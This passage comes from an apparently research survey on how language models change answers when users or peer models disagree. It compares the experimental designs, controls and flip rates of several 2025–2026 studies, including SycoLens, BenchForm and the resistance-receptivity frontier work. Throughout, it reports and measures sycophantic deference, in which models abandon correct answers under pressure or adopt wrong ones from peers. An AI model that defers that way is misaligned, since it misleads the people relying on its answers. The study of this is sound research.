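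Excluding the uncertain questions lowered the average switch rates by only 2 to 3 points, so instability explains little of the switching in this study. Guo and colleagues used ordinary benchmark questions, whereas Hao and colleagues kept only those on which copies disagreed. But a model that gives the same first answer 100 times may still change it when a prompt offers a choice between keeping it and switching. Guo and colleagues attribute all switching on the unanimous questions to sycophancy, but they would need a control with no suggestion to support that.

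### SycoLens and the deleted line

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) developed SycoLens, a protocol that combines repeated draws with a closely matched control. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The disagreement comes from a user, so the effect sizes may not carry over to peers, but the same method would work with a peer's message.

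Most of their results come from 240 short accounts of everyday actions, which the model judges morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang save one of the model's answers and replay the conversation up to that point. They then add a line from the user, such as "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", and a fixed request for a final answer. The control deletes the user's line and leaves every other character unchanged. The effect of the line is

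flip rate with the line − flip rate with the line deleted,

averaged over the items.

In one account, the narrator pours water on a man's open wound to clean it. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 of its initial answers. It gave the same verdict in the control but answered "wrong" with the user's line added.

Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, so the effect could come from any extra text. The results for the other lines that Huang and Zhang tested are evidence against this. Two insults and the question "Are you sure?" raised flip rates by only about 2 to 3 points on average. Lines stating the opposite opinion raised them by 12 to 13 points, and the stronger objections that named no verdict raised them by about 8.

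The 21 initial answers also show how settled the model is on each item. Huang and Zhang counted an item as undecided if at least 4 of the 21 answers gave the less common verdict. The fairly confident opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on undecided items than on items where all 21 answers agreed. For the objection "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 36.5 points. Sonnet 5's flip rate rose by 91.7 points on its ten undecided items, compared with 25.5 points over all 240.

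The odds rule predicts this larger effect near indecision, since weak evidence can change an answer held at 52% but not one held at 95%. Discarding unstable answers therefore has another drawback, because they are often the ones that another party influences most. Settled items are so numerous, however, that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions. Some of these items may be less settled than they look, since 21 identical answers are compatible with up to a 13% chance of giving the other one.

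The baseline again varied by model. With the user's line deleted, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on long arithmetic problems, while Sonnet 5 and two other models changed about 1% or fewer on their hardest problems. On the moral items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed its original verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays, and never in the control.

### Returning to a usual answer

A model can seem easy or hard to influence depending on which of its answers the researcher recorded first. Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 80% of fresh attempts. A second, independent answer would differ from the first 20% of the time if the recorded answer was "acceptable", and 80% of the time if it was "wrong". In the second case, the model is returning to its usual answer, but the researcher may attribute the change to an objection that came just before it.

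Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with one of the model's own less common answers in place of its usual one. When the user disagreed with that answer and was fairly confident, the flip rate was 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points higher than in the control for nine of the ten models in the main analysis. The increase was similar for user lines with quite different content. Agreement from the user made eight of the ten models less likely to flip, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned about 39% of their unusual answers after the user endorsed them, which deference to the user cannot explain.

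The deleted-line control does not fully remove this effect. When there is no objection, a model that sees its earlier answer stays closer to that answer than it would if it started fresh. An objection can weaken this tendency, and the model then returns to the answer it would normally give. The resulting flip counts as an effect of the objection, which in a sense it is, but the model may have given no weight to the user's belief.

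The same problem affects debates between copies of one model, because the peers' answers are more samples from the same model. If four copies of GPT-4o answer C and one answers B, C is probably the model's usual answer. Among the stable pairs in the experiment by Hao and colleagues whose first answer was correct, copies with no support from the other four switched to a peer's wrong answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% for copies with three supporters. The lone copies faced more opposition, but many had probably also started from an unusual answer. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can have the peers support an answer that the model almost never gives by itself. A switch to that answer would then not be a return to the model's usual one.

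## Experiments that fix the peer's answer and vary its argument

Researchers keep the peer's answer fixed and vary only its argument to test which of the two changed a model's answer. A no-peer control can show only that the peer's message as a whole changed it. A model that follows evidence should adopt the peer's answer more often when the reasons are good than when they are empty, while a model that simply defers to the peer should adopt it equally often in both cases.

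### The four combinations of answer and argument

The full design has four kinds of message, because the peer's answer may be right or wrong and its argument may be sound or unsound. This table uses invented rates to show how often three models with different habits would replace their own answer with the peer's.

| Peer's message | Follows arguments | Goes along with peers | Solves the question again |
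|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound argument | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Right answer, unsound argument | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answer, sound argument | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Wrong answer, unsound argument | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Sensitivity to argument quality | 40 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Sensitivity to argument quality is the adoption rate for sound arguments minus the rate for unsound ones, averaged over right and wrong answers. For the model that follows arguments, the difference is 40 points whether the answer is right or wrong.

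A score of zero does not prove conformity, because a model that solves the question again also ignores the peer's reasons and so scores zero. However, that model adopts right answers far more often than wrong ones.

In ordinary debates, sound arguments usually come with right answers, and unsound arguments with wrong ones. An experiment that tested only those two combinations would find a 65-point difference between them for the model that ignores its peers' reasons, almost as large as the 70-point difference for the model that follows those reasons.

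No argument for a wrong answer can be logically sound, because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion. Researchers can instead use arguments whose statements are all true and relevant but leave out a decisive fact. For example, arguing that dolphins are fish because they live in the sea and have fins is better than arguing that they are fish because they have gills, although both arguments support the wrong answer.

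### One wrong answer with four kinds of support

Hao and colleagues tested part of this design, using only wrong answers. They took 500 cases from 100 questions on which GPT-4o seemed prone to drop a correct answer after reading its peers' rationales, so the rates apply to unusually susceptible cases. One peer gave the same wrong answer in four ways: alone, with an assertion that it was correct, with generic text, or with a plausible but wrong rationale written for that question. The generic text consisted of claims that could accompany any answer to any question, such as that the answer fitted the overall context and that there was no clear reason to exclude it.

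| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with the specific rationale than with the generic text, so none of them responded to all reasons alike. The difference was 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus and 25.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4o's difference is small partly because its adoption rate with the generic text was already 78.2%, which left little room for an increase. The specific rationale multiplied the odds of adoption by 1.9 for GPT-4o, 2.1 for Qwen3-Plus and 4.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

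Compared with the assertion, the generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by 13.4 points, lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12.0 and made no clear difference to Qwen3-Plus's.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's response may be reasonable, because an empty argument can be evidence against the answer it supports. Suppose a peer is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and gives empty reasons for 20% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the peer answers C, that answer alone multiplies the odds on C by 7/3. Empty reasons multiply them by 2/5, so the whole message slightly lowers the odds on C.

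GPT-4o's response to generic text is less certain than the table suggests. Hao and colleagues also ran 500 cases with different materials, in which generic text raised adoption by only 2.0 points over a bare answer. In a third test, on 145 cases, generic text raised it by 2.1 points over an assertion. The specific rationale added a further 12.2 and 22.1 points, respectively, so its effect is better established.

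Each prompt presented the correct answer as the model's previous answer, but GPT-4o had given that answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, it had originally chosen the same wrong answer as the peer. When GPT-4o adopted the peer's answer, it may therefore sometimes have been returning to its own. In the version with different materials, GPT-4o chose that wrong answer 8.2% of the time with no peer and 63.6% of the time when the peer gave an answer without an argument. The peer's message clearly mattered, but it may have worked partly by making GPT-4o less likely to keep an answer it had never given.

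The 145 cases also show that a single test of stability is unreliable. Hao and colleagues had chosen them because GPT-4o answered correctly without a peer and kept its answer when a peer gave a wrong answer without an argument. When they ran the cases again with new prompts and materials, GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer 45.5% of the time, even without an argument.

### Stock reasons and claims of certainty

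In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo compared three kinds of message across 23 open-weight models. Four peers, described as AI assistants, all gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly alone. The table gives the share of these questions on which the models switched to the peers' answer. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice, while SimpleQA asks factual questions without answer options.

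| Peers' message | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Answer with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| Answer with asserted certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Hussain and Nielbo always gave the same reason for the peer's answer, that it "aligns with the standard interpretation", which contains no evidence about any particular question. Adding this reason raised adoption of the answer in only 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and 12 on GPQA, about as many as chance would produce if the reason made no difference. They conclude that models treat asserted certainty as grounds for suspicion and a stated reason as evidence, but the second conclusion goes too far given these results. Nearly all the models also had to answer the multiple-choice questions immediately with a single letter, so they could not have examined a better argument in writing.

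The effect of certainty is much more consistent. Saying "I am absolutely certain" lowered adoption in 21 of the 23 models on both MMLU and GPQA, and in all 23 on SimpleQA.

In Ni's *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), an assertive note misled Qwen3.5-27B more than a hedged one did, which seems to be the opposite result. But Ni's assertive note was a plain "The answer is B", which is close to Hussain and Nielbo's bare answer, and the hedged note said the writer was not sure. The two results are compatible if a plain statement persuades more than either a hedge or a claim of absolute certainty. Ni's notes came from a session organiser, a professor or "another participant", and the prompt did not identify any of them as a language model, so the numbers may not carry over to peers.

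### Rationales from real peers and from unrelated problems

Constructed messages may differ from the rationales that peers actually write. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o read rationales their peers had written. To compare right and wrong peer answers, the researchers adjusted for how many peers shared each copy's first answer and considered only copies that had kept that answer in the no-peer control. Adding rationales to bare answers raised harmful adoption by 7.7 points among initially correct copies and beneficial adoption by 7.3 points among initially wrong copies with at least one correct peer.

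The rationales therefore persuaded the copies without making them more selective. This may be because the peers were copies of the same model, so a flawed argument that one copy writes is likely to persuade another.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) replaced peers' rationales with rationales from unrelated problems. Teams of ten copies of a model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. Each copy read the other nine copies' answers and rationales in the debate condition, reasoning about other problems in the unrelated condition, and only its own previous answer in a no-peer control. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of math word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects.

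| Model and questions | Debate | Unrelated rationales | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Teams that read relevant rationales were more accurate than teams that read irrelevant ones in only one of the six comparisons, by 1.3 points. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered Ministral-3-8B's accuracy by 27.6 points compared with having no peers, but unrelated text alone lowered it by 17.0 points. Much of the apparent harm from peer influence may therefore have come from the long prompt, although this comparison used only 100 problems.

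The control removes the peers' answers to the question along with their reasons, so it does not isolate the quality of an argument. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the control's coherent reasoning about another problem may still contain a useful arithmetic method or an example of the required format. The debate condition also cut each peer's rationale to about 140 tokens, roughly 100 words, so a copy may have had to judge an argument without its final steps.

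### Arguments for the model's own answer

The model's earlier answer may also come with an argument, which Huang and Zhang varied in SycoLens by writing different texts into the model's previous turn. The disagreement came from a user, so these results do not directly measure how models respond to peers.

On moral questions, nine models were on average only 3.1 points less likely to give way to a fairly confident user when their answer included a rationale than when it was a bare verdict. Among the five models that had shifted by more than 5 points with a bare verdict, the difference was 6.3 points. Huang and Zhang then replaced the rationale with filler of similar length that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument. Across the four Anthropic models they tested this way, the filler protected the answer almost as well as the rationale did (a 2.2-point difference), so most of the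 protection came from the text's length and form.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. Its rationale protected the answer by 14.2 points more than neutral filler text that contained no claim of careful thought.

The content of an argument mattered more on an arithmetic task in which a model had to track two counters through many rounds. User objections made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon the correct answer 4 to 6 points more often than no objection did when its previous turn contained a full, correct derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when that turn contained just the final value and verdict. Filler stating that the work had been checked gave about a third of the derivation's protection when the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, and about three-quarters when the user said "I don't think your answer is right". On six new versions of the task, however, the derivation's advantage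 over the bare value was smaller for Sonnet 4.6 and no longer statistically clear.

Ni tested whether an argument protects an answer only when the model believes it wrote the argument. When Qwen3.5-27B first saw its own correct worked solution, a wrong note without a rationale lost most of its effect, and a false rationale lost about half. The protection was similar when the prompt attributed the solution to another participant. In the latitude experiment, however, Gemma 3 12B's first answer, shown without reasoning, stopped influencing it once the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Ownership may matter less when the answer comes with reasoning, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

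This protection also applies to wrong answers. A bare correct note fixed 80% of Qwen3.5-27B's wrong answers when no earlier answer was in view, but only 23% after the model saw its own mistaken reasoning.

### Length, position and plausibility

The messages in the four-condition test differed in length as well as reasoning. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific rationale was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. Hao and colleagues therefore do not claim to have isolated the effect of explanation quality.

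In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) varied the argument's length. Each of seven models wrote arguments of one, three, five and ten sentences for wrong options. In a new conversation, the same model answered the question, read one of these arguments with no speaker named, and answered again. The average rate at which models abandoned correct answers barely changed with length, from 48.4% for one sentence to 50.2% for ten. The rate rose by about 10 percentage points for two small Qwen models and changed by less than 4 points for the other five.

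This makes length alone an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 25-point response to a specific rationale. It does not rule length out, because that model was not among the seven and a longer argument also makes more claims.

Differences between models were far larger than the effect of length. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, while Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%, which left little room for a better argument to move it further. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not include a bare-answer condition, so their rates do not show how much the arguments added to the effect of simply naming another option.

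An argument's measured effect can depend on where it appears in the prompt. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it almost always answered correctly by itself. Adding a false rationale to a wrong note raised the error rate from 21.7% to 40.4% (about 19 points) when the note came after the answer options, and from about 14% to 67.2% (about 53 points) when it came before the question. If an experiment changes both the position of the peer's message and its reasons, researchers could mistake the effect of position for sensitivity to argument quality.

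Fluency is harder to hold constant, because a clear explanation usually reads better than a confused one. Human ratings of persuasiveness may not help much. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that eight models' judgements about whether an argument would change a belief agreed only slightly with human labels. The differences depended on how the argument was written and its persuasive strategy.

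The main limitation of the four-condition test is that it doesn't separate plausibility from soundness. All the specific rationales supported wrong answers, so the test measures whether convincing arguments work better than empty ones, not whether good arguments work better than bad ones. A model that detected every flaw would reject the wrong answer in all four conditions, and a model that always went along would accept it in all four, so neither would show a difference between conditions. Their adoption rates would distinguish them, but a difference of 25 points between conditions is not clearly better or worse than one of 9.

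### Bad arguments for right answers

Very few experiments cover all four combinations of right or wrong answers with good or bad arguments. Ni comes fairly close by pairing wrong notes with false rationales and correct notes with true ones. But these two combinations also occur in ordinary debates, and the design has no bad arguments for right answers.

That missing combination matters because a model can improve its score by changing its answer for a poor reason. A model might start with B, read a nonsensical argument for C and switch to C. If C is right, the switch counts as a beneficial correction, even if the model would have accepted the same nonsense for a wrong answer.

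Two studies attach bad reasoning to correct answers, but they ask models to check the result and don't measure whether the models change their own answers. In one test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), one prompt requests a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and a second asks a model to judge whether the explanation is wrong even though the answer is correct.

*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) describes a verifier that returns an answer and judges whether the evidence supports the whole output. If the answer is easy to find in the evidence, a corrupted rationale need not change the verifier's answer, but the verifier may still reasonably reject the output as a whole. The study distinguishes two mistakes: penalising a correct answer for its bad rationale when the task requires only the answer, and continuing to accept an invalid rationale.

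Researchers could use these materials to test belief revision by giving them to models that had first chosen a different answer. They would then need to compare the adoption rates with those for sound arguments supporting the same right answers.

### Conformity or a missed flaw

One of Hao and colleagues' wrong rationales is an argument that a standard GARCH model, a formula for how the volatility of financial returns changes over time, can capture the tendency of market falls to increase volatility more than equally large rises do. The rationale includes the fact that volatility in the model depends on squared past shocks. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a fall and an equal rise have the same effect, which contradicts the conclusion. A language model that adopts this answer may have checked the argument and missed the contradiction, or may not have checked the argument at all.

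A model that misses a flaw in an argument is not conforming if it responds reasonably to how convincing the argument seems. Suppose peers write arguments that the model cannot fault for 60% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. Such an argument should then triple the model's odds that the peer's answer is right, in addition to any update from seeing the answer itself. In the four-condition test, every such argument supported a wrong answer, but the models could not have known this. They could have adopted wrong answers most of the time while following a policy that works well with ordinary peers.

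Kelly's objection to the equal weight view applies here too. The model's input included both the question and the flawed argument, so its new belief may be unreasonable even if it gave the peer's answer the right weight. In that case the error is in its reasoning, and prompting it to resist its peers would not help it find the flaw.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by asking the model to check the argument in a new conversation, without a peer or an earlier answer. If the model finds the flaw there but adopts the answer when a peer presents the same argument, inability to find the flaw cannot explain the change. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, in which models often deferred to a counterargument in conversation even though they could identify the correct response when they saw both responses side by side. The comparison is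 imperfect because seeing both responses together may make the flaw easier to notice.

A model's written reply can also show whether it found a flaw. Huang and Zhang inserted arithmetic derivations, each with an error in one round, into the models' own previous turns and then had a user object. In 39% of sampled replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the faulty round or gave that round's correct value, and it corrected the final answer every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not identify the error in any sampled reply, so its failures on this task may be due as much to weak checking as to deference.

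## Comparing changes for the better with changes for the worse

Even a rational agent sometimes abandons a correct answer because a peer is wrong, so a harmful flip does not prove that a model weighed its peer badly. Suppose an agent answers 100 two-option questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. Its confidence is calibrated, so it gets 45 of the 50 confident answers and 30 of the 50 unsure ones right. Its peer is right 80% of the time. Under the odds rule, the agent should switch only when the peer contradicts an unsure answer.

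If the peer contradicts all 75 correct answers, the agent abandons 30 of them, or 40%. If the peer contradicts all 25 wrong answers, the agent corrects 20 of them, or 80%. The beneficial rate is higher because a calibrated agent makes most of its mistakes on answers it is unsure of. In ordinary use, where the peer is right 80% of the time, the agent would lose 6 correct answers and fix 16 mistakes, raising its accuracy from 75% to 85%.

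The same reasoning applies to any calibrated agent that switches only when its confidence is below some level. On two-option questions, its beneficial flip rate is at least as high as its harmful flip rate, and the two are equal if it is equally confident in every answer. If the test treats both directions alike, a model with a higher harmful rate may therefore be poorly calibrated or switching for bad reasons.

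### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

The benchmark BenchForm (Weng et al., ICLR 2025) measures changes for the better and changes for the worse separately. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its mistakes when six peers gave the right answer, and abandoned 28.9% of its correct answers when six peers gave a wrong one. The rate of beneficial changes was higher than the rate of harmful ones in six of seven Llama and Qwen models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 32.3% of its mistakes and abandoned 35.3% of its correct answers.

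BenchForm also has an independence rate, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct in two kinds of longer conversation. The peers either answer several questions correctly and then get the last one wrong, or get the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. The rate was 57.6% for Qwen2-72B and 19.6% for the smaller Qwen2-7B. A peer's good record gives a model some reason to trust that peer's next answer, so a low rate is not necessarily a fault.

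Qu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They compared unanimous peers with a baseline of peers who disagreed with one another.

| Model | Harmful flips, mixed peers | Harmful flips, all peers wrong | Beneficial flips, mixed peers | Beneficial flips, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
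| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with mixed peers, wrong peers raised harmful flips by 47.3 percentage points, while right peers raised beneficial flips by only 18.8. But the mixed baseline already favors the right answer. Three of the six peers give the right answer, and the other three each choose a different wrong one, so on a four-option question the right answer leads every wrong option by two votes. If all six peers are right, its lead over the model's own wrong answer grows by four votes, to six. If all six are wrong, it moves eight votes, from two ahead to six behind. If the peers were independent and equally reliable, an ideal observer's log odds would also move twice as far in the all-wrong condition as in the all-right one.

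Comparing the final rates avoids this problem and gives a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. The choice of measure also changes the result for individual models. Qwen2.5-7B looks much easier to mislead than to correct if one compares the increases, but slightly easier to correct if one compares the final rates. For Mistral-7B it is the other way round. Only Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B are easier to mislead on both measures.

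Part of the conflict with BenchForm comes from the choice of models. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both studies and was easier to mislead than to correct in both. Qwen2-7B's rates in BenchForm, 98.7% beneficial and 95.3% harmful, are almost the same as those of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

Instability also raises the rate of harmful flips more than the rate of beneficial ones, because a question usually has several wrong answers and only one right one. If a model changes 30% of its answers at random on four-option questions, all its flips from correct answers are harmful, but only a third of its flips from wrong answers are beneficial. Its harmful flip rate is therefore 30% and its beneficial flip rate is 10%. Mistral-7B changed 44.3% of its answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure. Qu and colleagues do not split those flips by direction, so readers cannot subtract them from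 the rates in the table.

Qu and colleagues also suggest that questions a model initially got wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much peers can help. But when peers give bare answers, the odds rule predicts the opposite, because a model should be less confident on a hard question and so more willing to accept a peer's answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, average receptivity rose from 59.6% on MMLU to 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA as the questions became harder for the models, while resistance fell from 74.9% to 41.1% and 17.8%. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise reports that models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, though the pressure there came from users and cited authorities. A model would be difficult to correct on hard questions if it were confident in its mistakes, which would be a failure of calibration.

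### When no peer has the right answer

In ordinary debates, a model that is wrong may have no peer to correct it. Hao and colleagues examined this in the October 2026 version of their paper, using the copies of GPT-4o that had kept their answers in the no-peer control. After seeing peers' bare answers, 20% of the initially correct copies switched to a wrong answer, and 19% of the initially wrong copies switched to the correct one, so peers seem to have done about as much harm as good.

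But 891 of the initially wrong copies (49.2%) had no correct peer, and so no correct answer to adopt. Every initially correct copy had at least one peer with a wrong answer, because the experiment used only questions on which the copies disagreed. Of the 920 initially wrong copies with a correct peer, 38% adopted its answer.

The two groups also differed in how much support they had from their peers. About half of the initially correct copies shared their answer with three of their four peers, compared with 29% of these 920 wrong copies. Hao and colleagues therefore compared copies with equal support.

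| Peers sharing the copy's answer | Harmful, bare answers | Beneficial, bare answers | Harmful, with rationales | Beneficial, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

When both groups received the same mix of support, beneficial adoption of bare answers exceeded harmful adoption by 8.75 points, about half the original 18-point difference. The gap was similar when the peers gave rationales.

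Copies with no support are most comparable to the models that faced six unanimous opponents in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Harmful adoption was also higher for these copies. The difference was small enough to be due to chance with bare answers, but it was 20 points with rationales. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The two situations differ somewhat even with equal support, because a lone correct copy can adopt any of its peers' wrong answers, while a lone wrong copy has to pick the correct one, which perhaps only one peer has given. In a separate test on 250 questions, Hao and colleagues kept a copy's wrong first answer fixed and changed only what its four peers said. The copy became more accurate as more peers gave the correct answer.

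The result is also less certain for other models. There were at least as many beneficial adoptions as harmful ones in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the balance between lost and recovered answers in live debates depended on the question set. On GSM-Hard, copies of Ministral-3-8B abandoned correct answers 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning.

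### The trade-off between resistance and receptivity

A designer who wants fewer harmful flips can tell a model to stand firm, but this may also prevent helpful ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested this by giving 23 models instructions meant to reduce conformity, once with four peers who were all wrong and once with four who were all right. The Devil's Advocate method instead had one of the four peers contradict the others with a different wrong answer. The table gives the average results on MMLU.

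| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Devil's Advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Focus only on the question and the facts | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits (Reflection) | 82.8% | 44.3% |
| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% |

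Every method except step-by-step reasoning required an immediate answer, and all the immediate-answer methods increased resistance but reduced receptivity. Reflection increased resistance the most, by 7.9 points, but reduced receptivity by 15.3 points. When resistance is plotted against receptivity, the first six rows of the table lie close to a downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the resistance-receptivity frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation (R²) in average resistance among these methods on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA.

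Six points are few for fitting a line, but the pattern also holds within individual models. The slope was negative for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two question sets. Hussain and Nielbo hoped the instruction to change only for a specific reason would improve both rates, but it fell on the same line as the others.

Their explanation, that a model told to trust its peers less will reject them whether they are right or wrong, is plausible, but it does not rule out a better instruction. The agent at the start of this section also saw only bare answers, and it was selective because it could identify which of its own answers were uncertain. An instruction that helped a model make better use of its confidence could raise both rates.

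An answer key would remove the trade-off, as an experiment by Hao and colleagues illustrates. They picked out the fifth of GPT-4o copies that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to think independently. Harmful adoption fell by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In another test, they used the answer key to select copies that were initially correct and at high risk of being misled. The same instruction then reduced harmful adoption by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6, because they had already excluded every copy that needed correcting.

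Training can produce a similar trade-off. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user, rather than a peer, suggested a wrong one. They also tested whether the models still corrected mistakes after reading a reference note with the relevant evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, training made Llama 3.1 8B give in to the user 32.9 points less often, but also use the evidence about 50 points less often.

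The trade-off did not always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 8B both less likely to give way and more likely to use evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained models on examples of both behaviours, both improved in 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Improving both should be easier in this study than in Hussain and Nielbo's, because a reference note looks different from an unsupported objection, so a model can learn to treat them differently.

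### Lucky guesses and answers a model can derive

Some of the correct answers in these tests are lucky guesses, which makes harmful flips look worse than they are. On average, the 23 models answered 36.9% of the GPQA questions correctly. If a model guesses evenly among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes one lucky guess for every three unlucky ones. With 63.1% of answers wrong, about 21% would be lucky guesses, or 57% of the correct answers. For MMLU, the same calculation gives about 12%.

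A model has little basis for keeping a lucky guess when peers disagree. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at the correct answers that a model had kept when a single peer gave a wrong one. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other correct answers. This suggests that guesses account for some of the harmful flips but not all. The number can't be determined this way, because the filter also selects answers that resist change for other reasons.

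Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, by 2.6 and 2.2 points, though neither gain is statistically clear on its own. Hussain and Nielbo divided the 57 MMLU subjects into 20 whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 that depend on recall, such as history and law. In the first group, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the second, it raised resistance by 0.9 points and lowered receptivity by 1.3, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

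Reasoning gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. If the model derives answer C, it has a reason to accept peers who say C and reject peers who say D. This helps only if its derivations are usually correct. On GPQA, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0, and SimpleQA tests facts that can't be derived. Models that solve more of the GPQA questions might improve on both measures there too.

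Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects only after they had seen that reasoning helped on one question set and not on the others, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. A rater who knew nothing about the study applied their written criterion and agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects. This is good evidence that they applied the criterion consistently, but the finding still needs a test on new questions.

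Qu and colleagues got a worse result from step-by-step reasoning. It reduced harmful flips from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but also reduced beneficial flips from 52.7% to 32.5% when peers unanimously gave the right one. These figures include prompts in which one peer had a title such as team leader. Their models reasoned about the question before seeing any peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in view. When it was wrong, it gave the model an argument for its mistake, and the share of initially wrong models that kept their answer despite six right peers rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. The models in Hussain and Nielbo's study were larger and worked through the question without seeing an earlier answer. A designer who wants a model to reason about its peers' answers may therefore do better to hide the model's first attempt from it.

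### Selectivity

A researcher can combine the two rates in a single score. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, use one called selectivity, which they take from the benchmark SycoBench-600:

selectivity = correct-update rate − wrong-flip rate.

The two scores are the beneficial flip rate after a user suggests the right option and the harmful flip rate after a user suggests a wrong one. They may not carry over to suggestions from peer models. The table covers eight of the ten models.

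| Model | Accuracy alone | Wrong flips | Correct updates | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | +71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | +62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | +54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | +52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 24.9% | 70.5% | +45.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | +27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
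| Gemma3-4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

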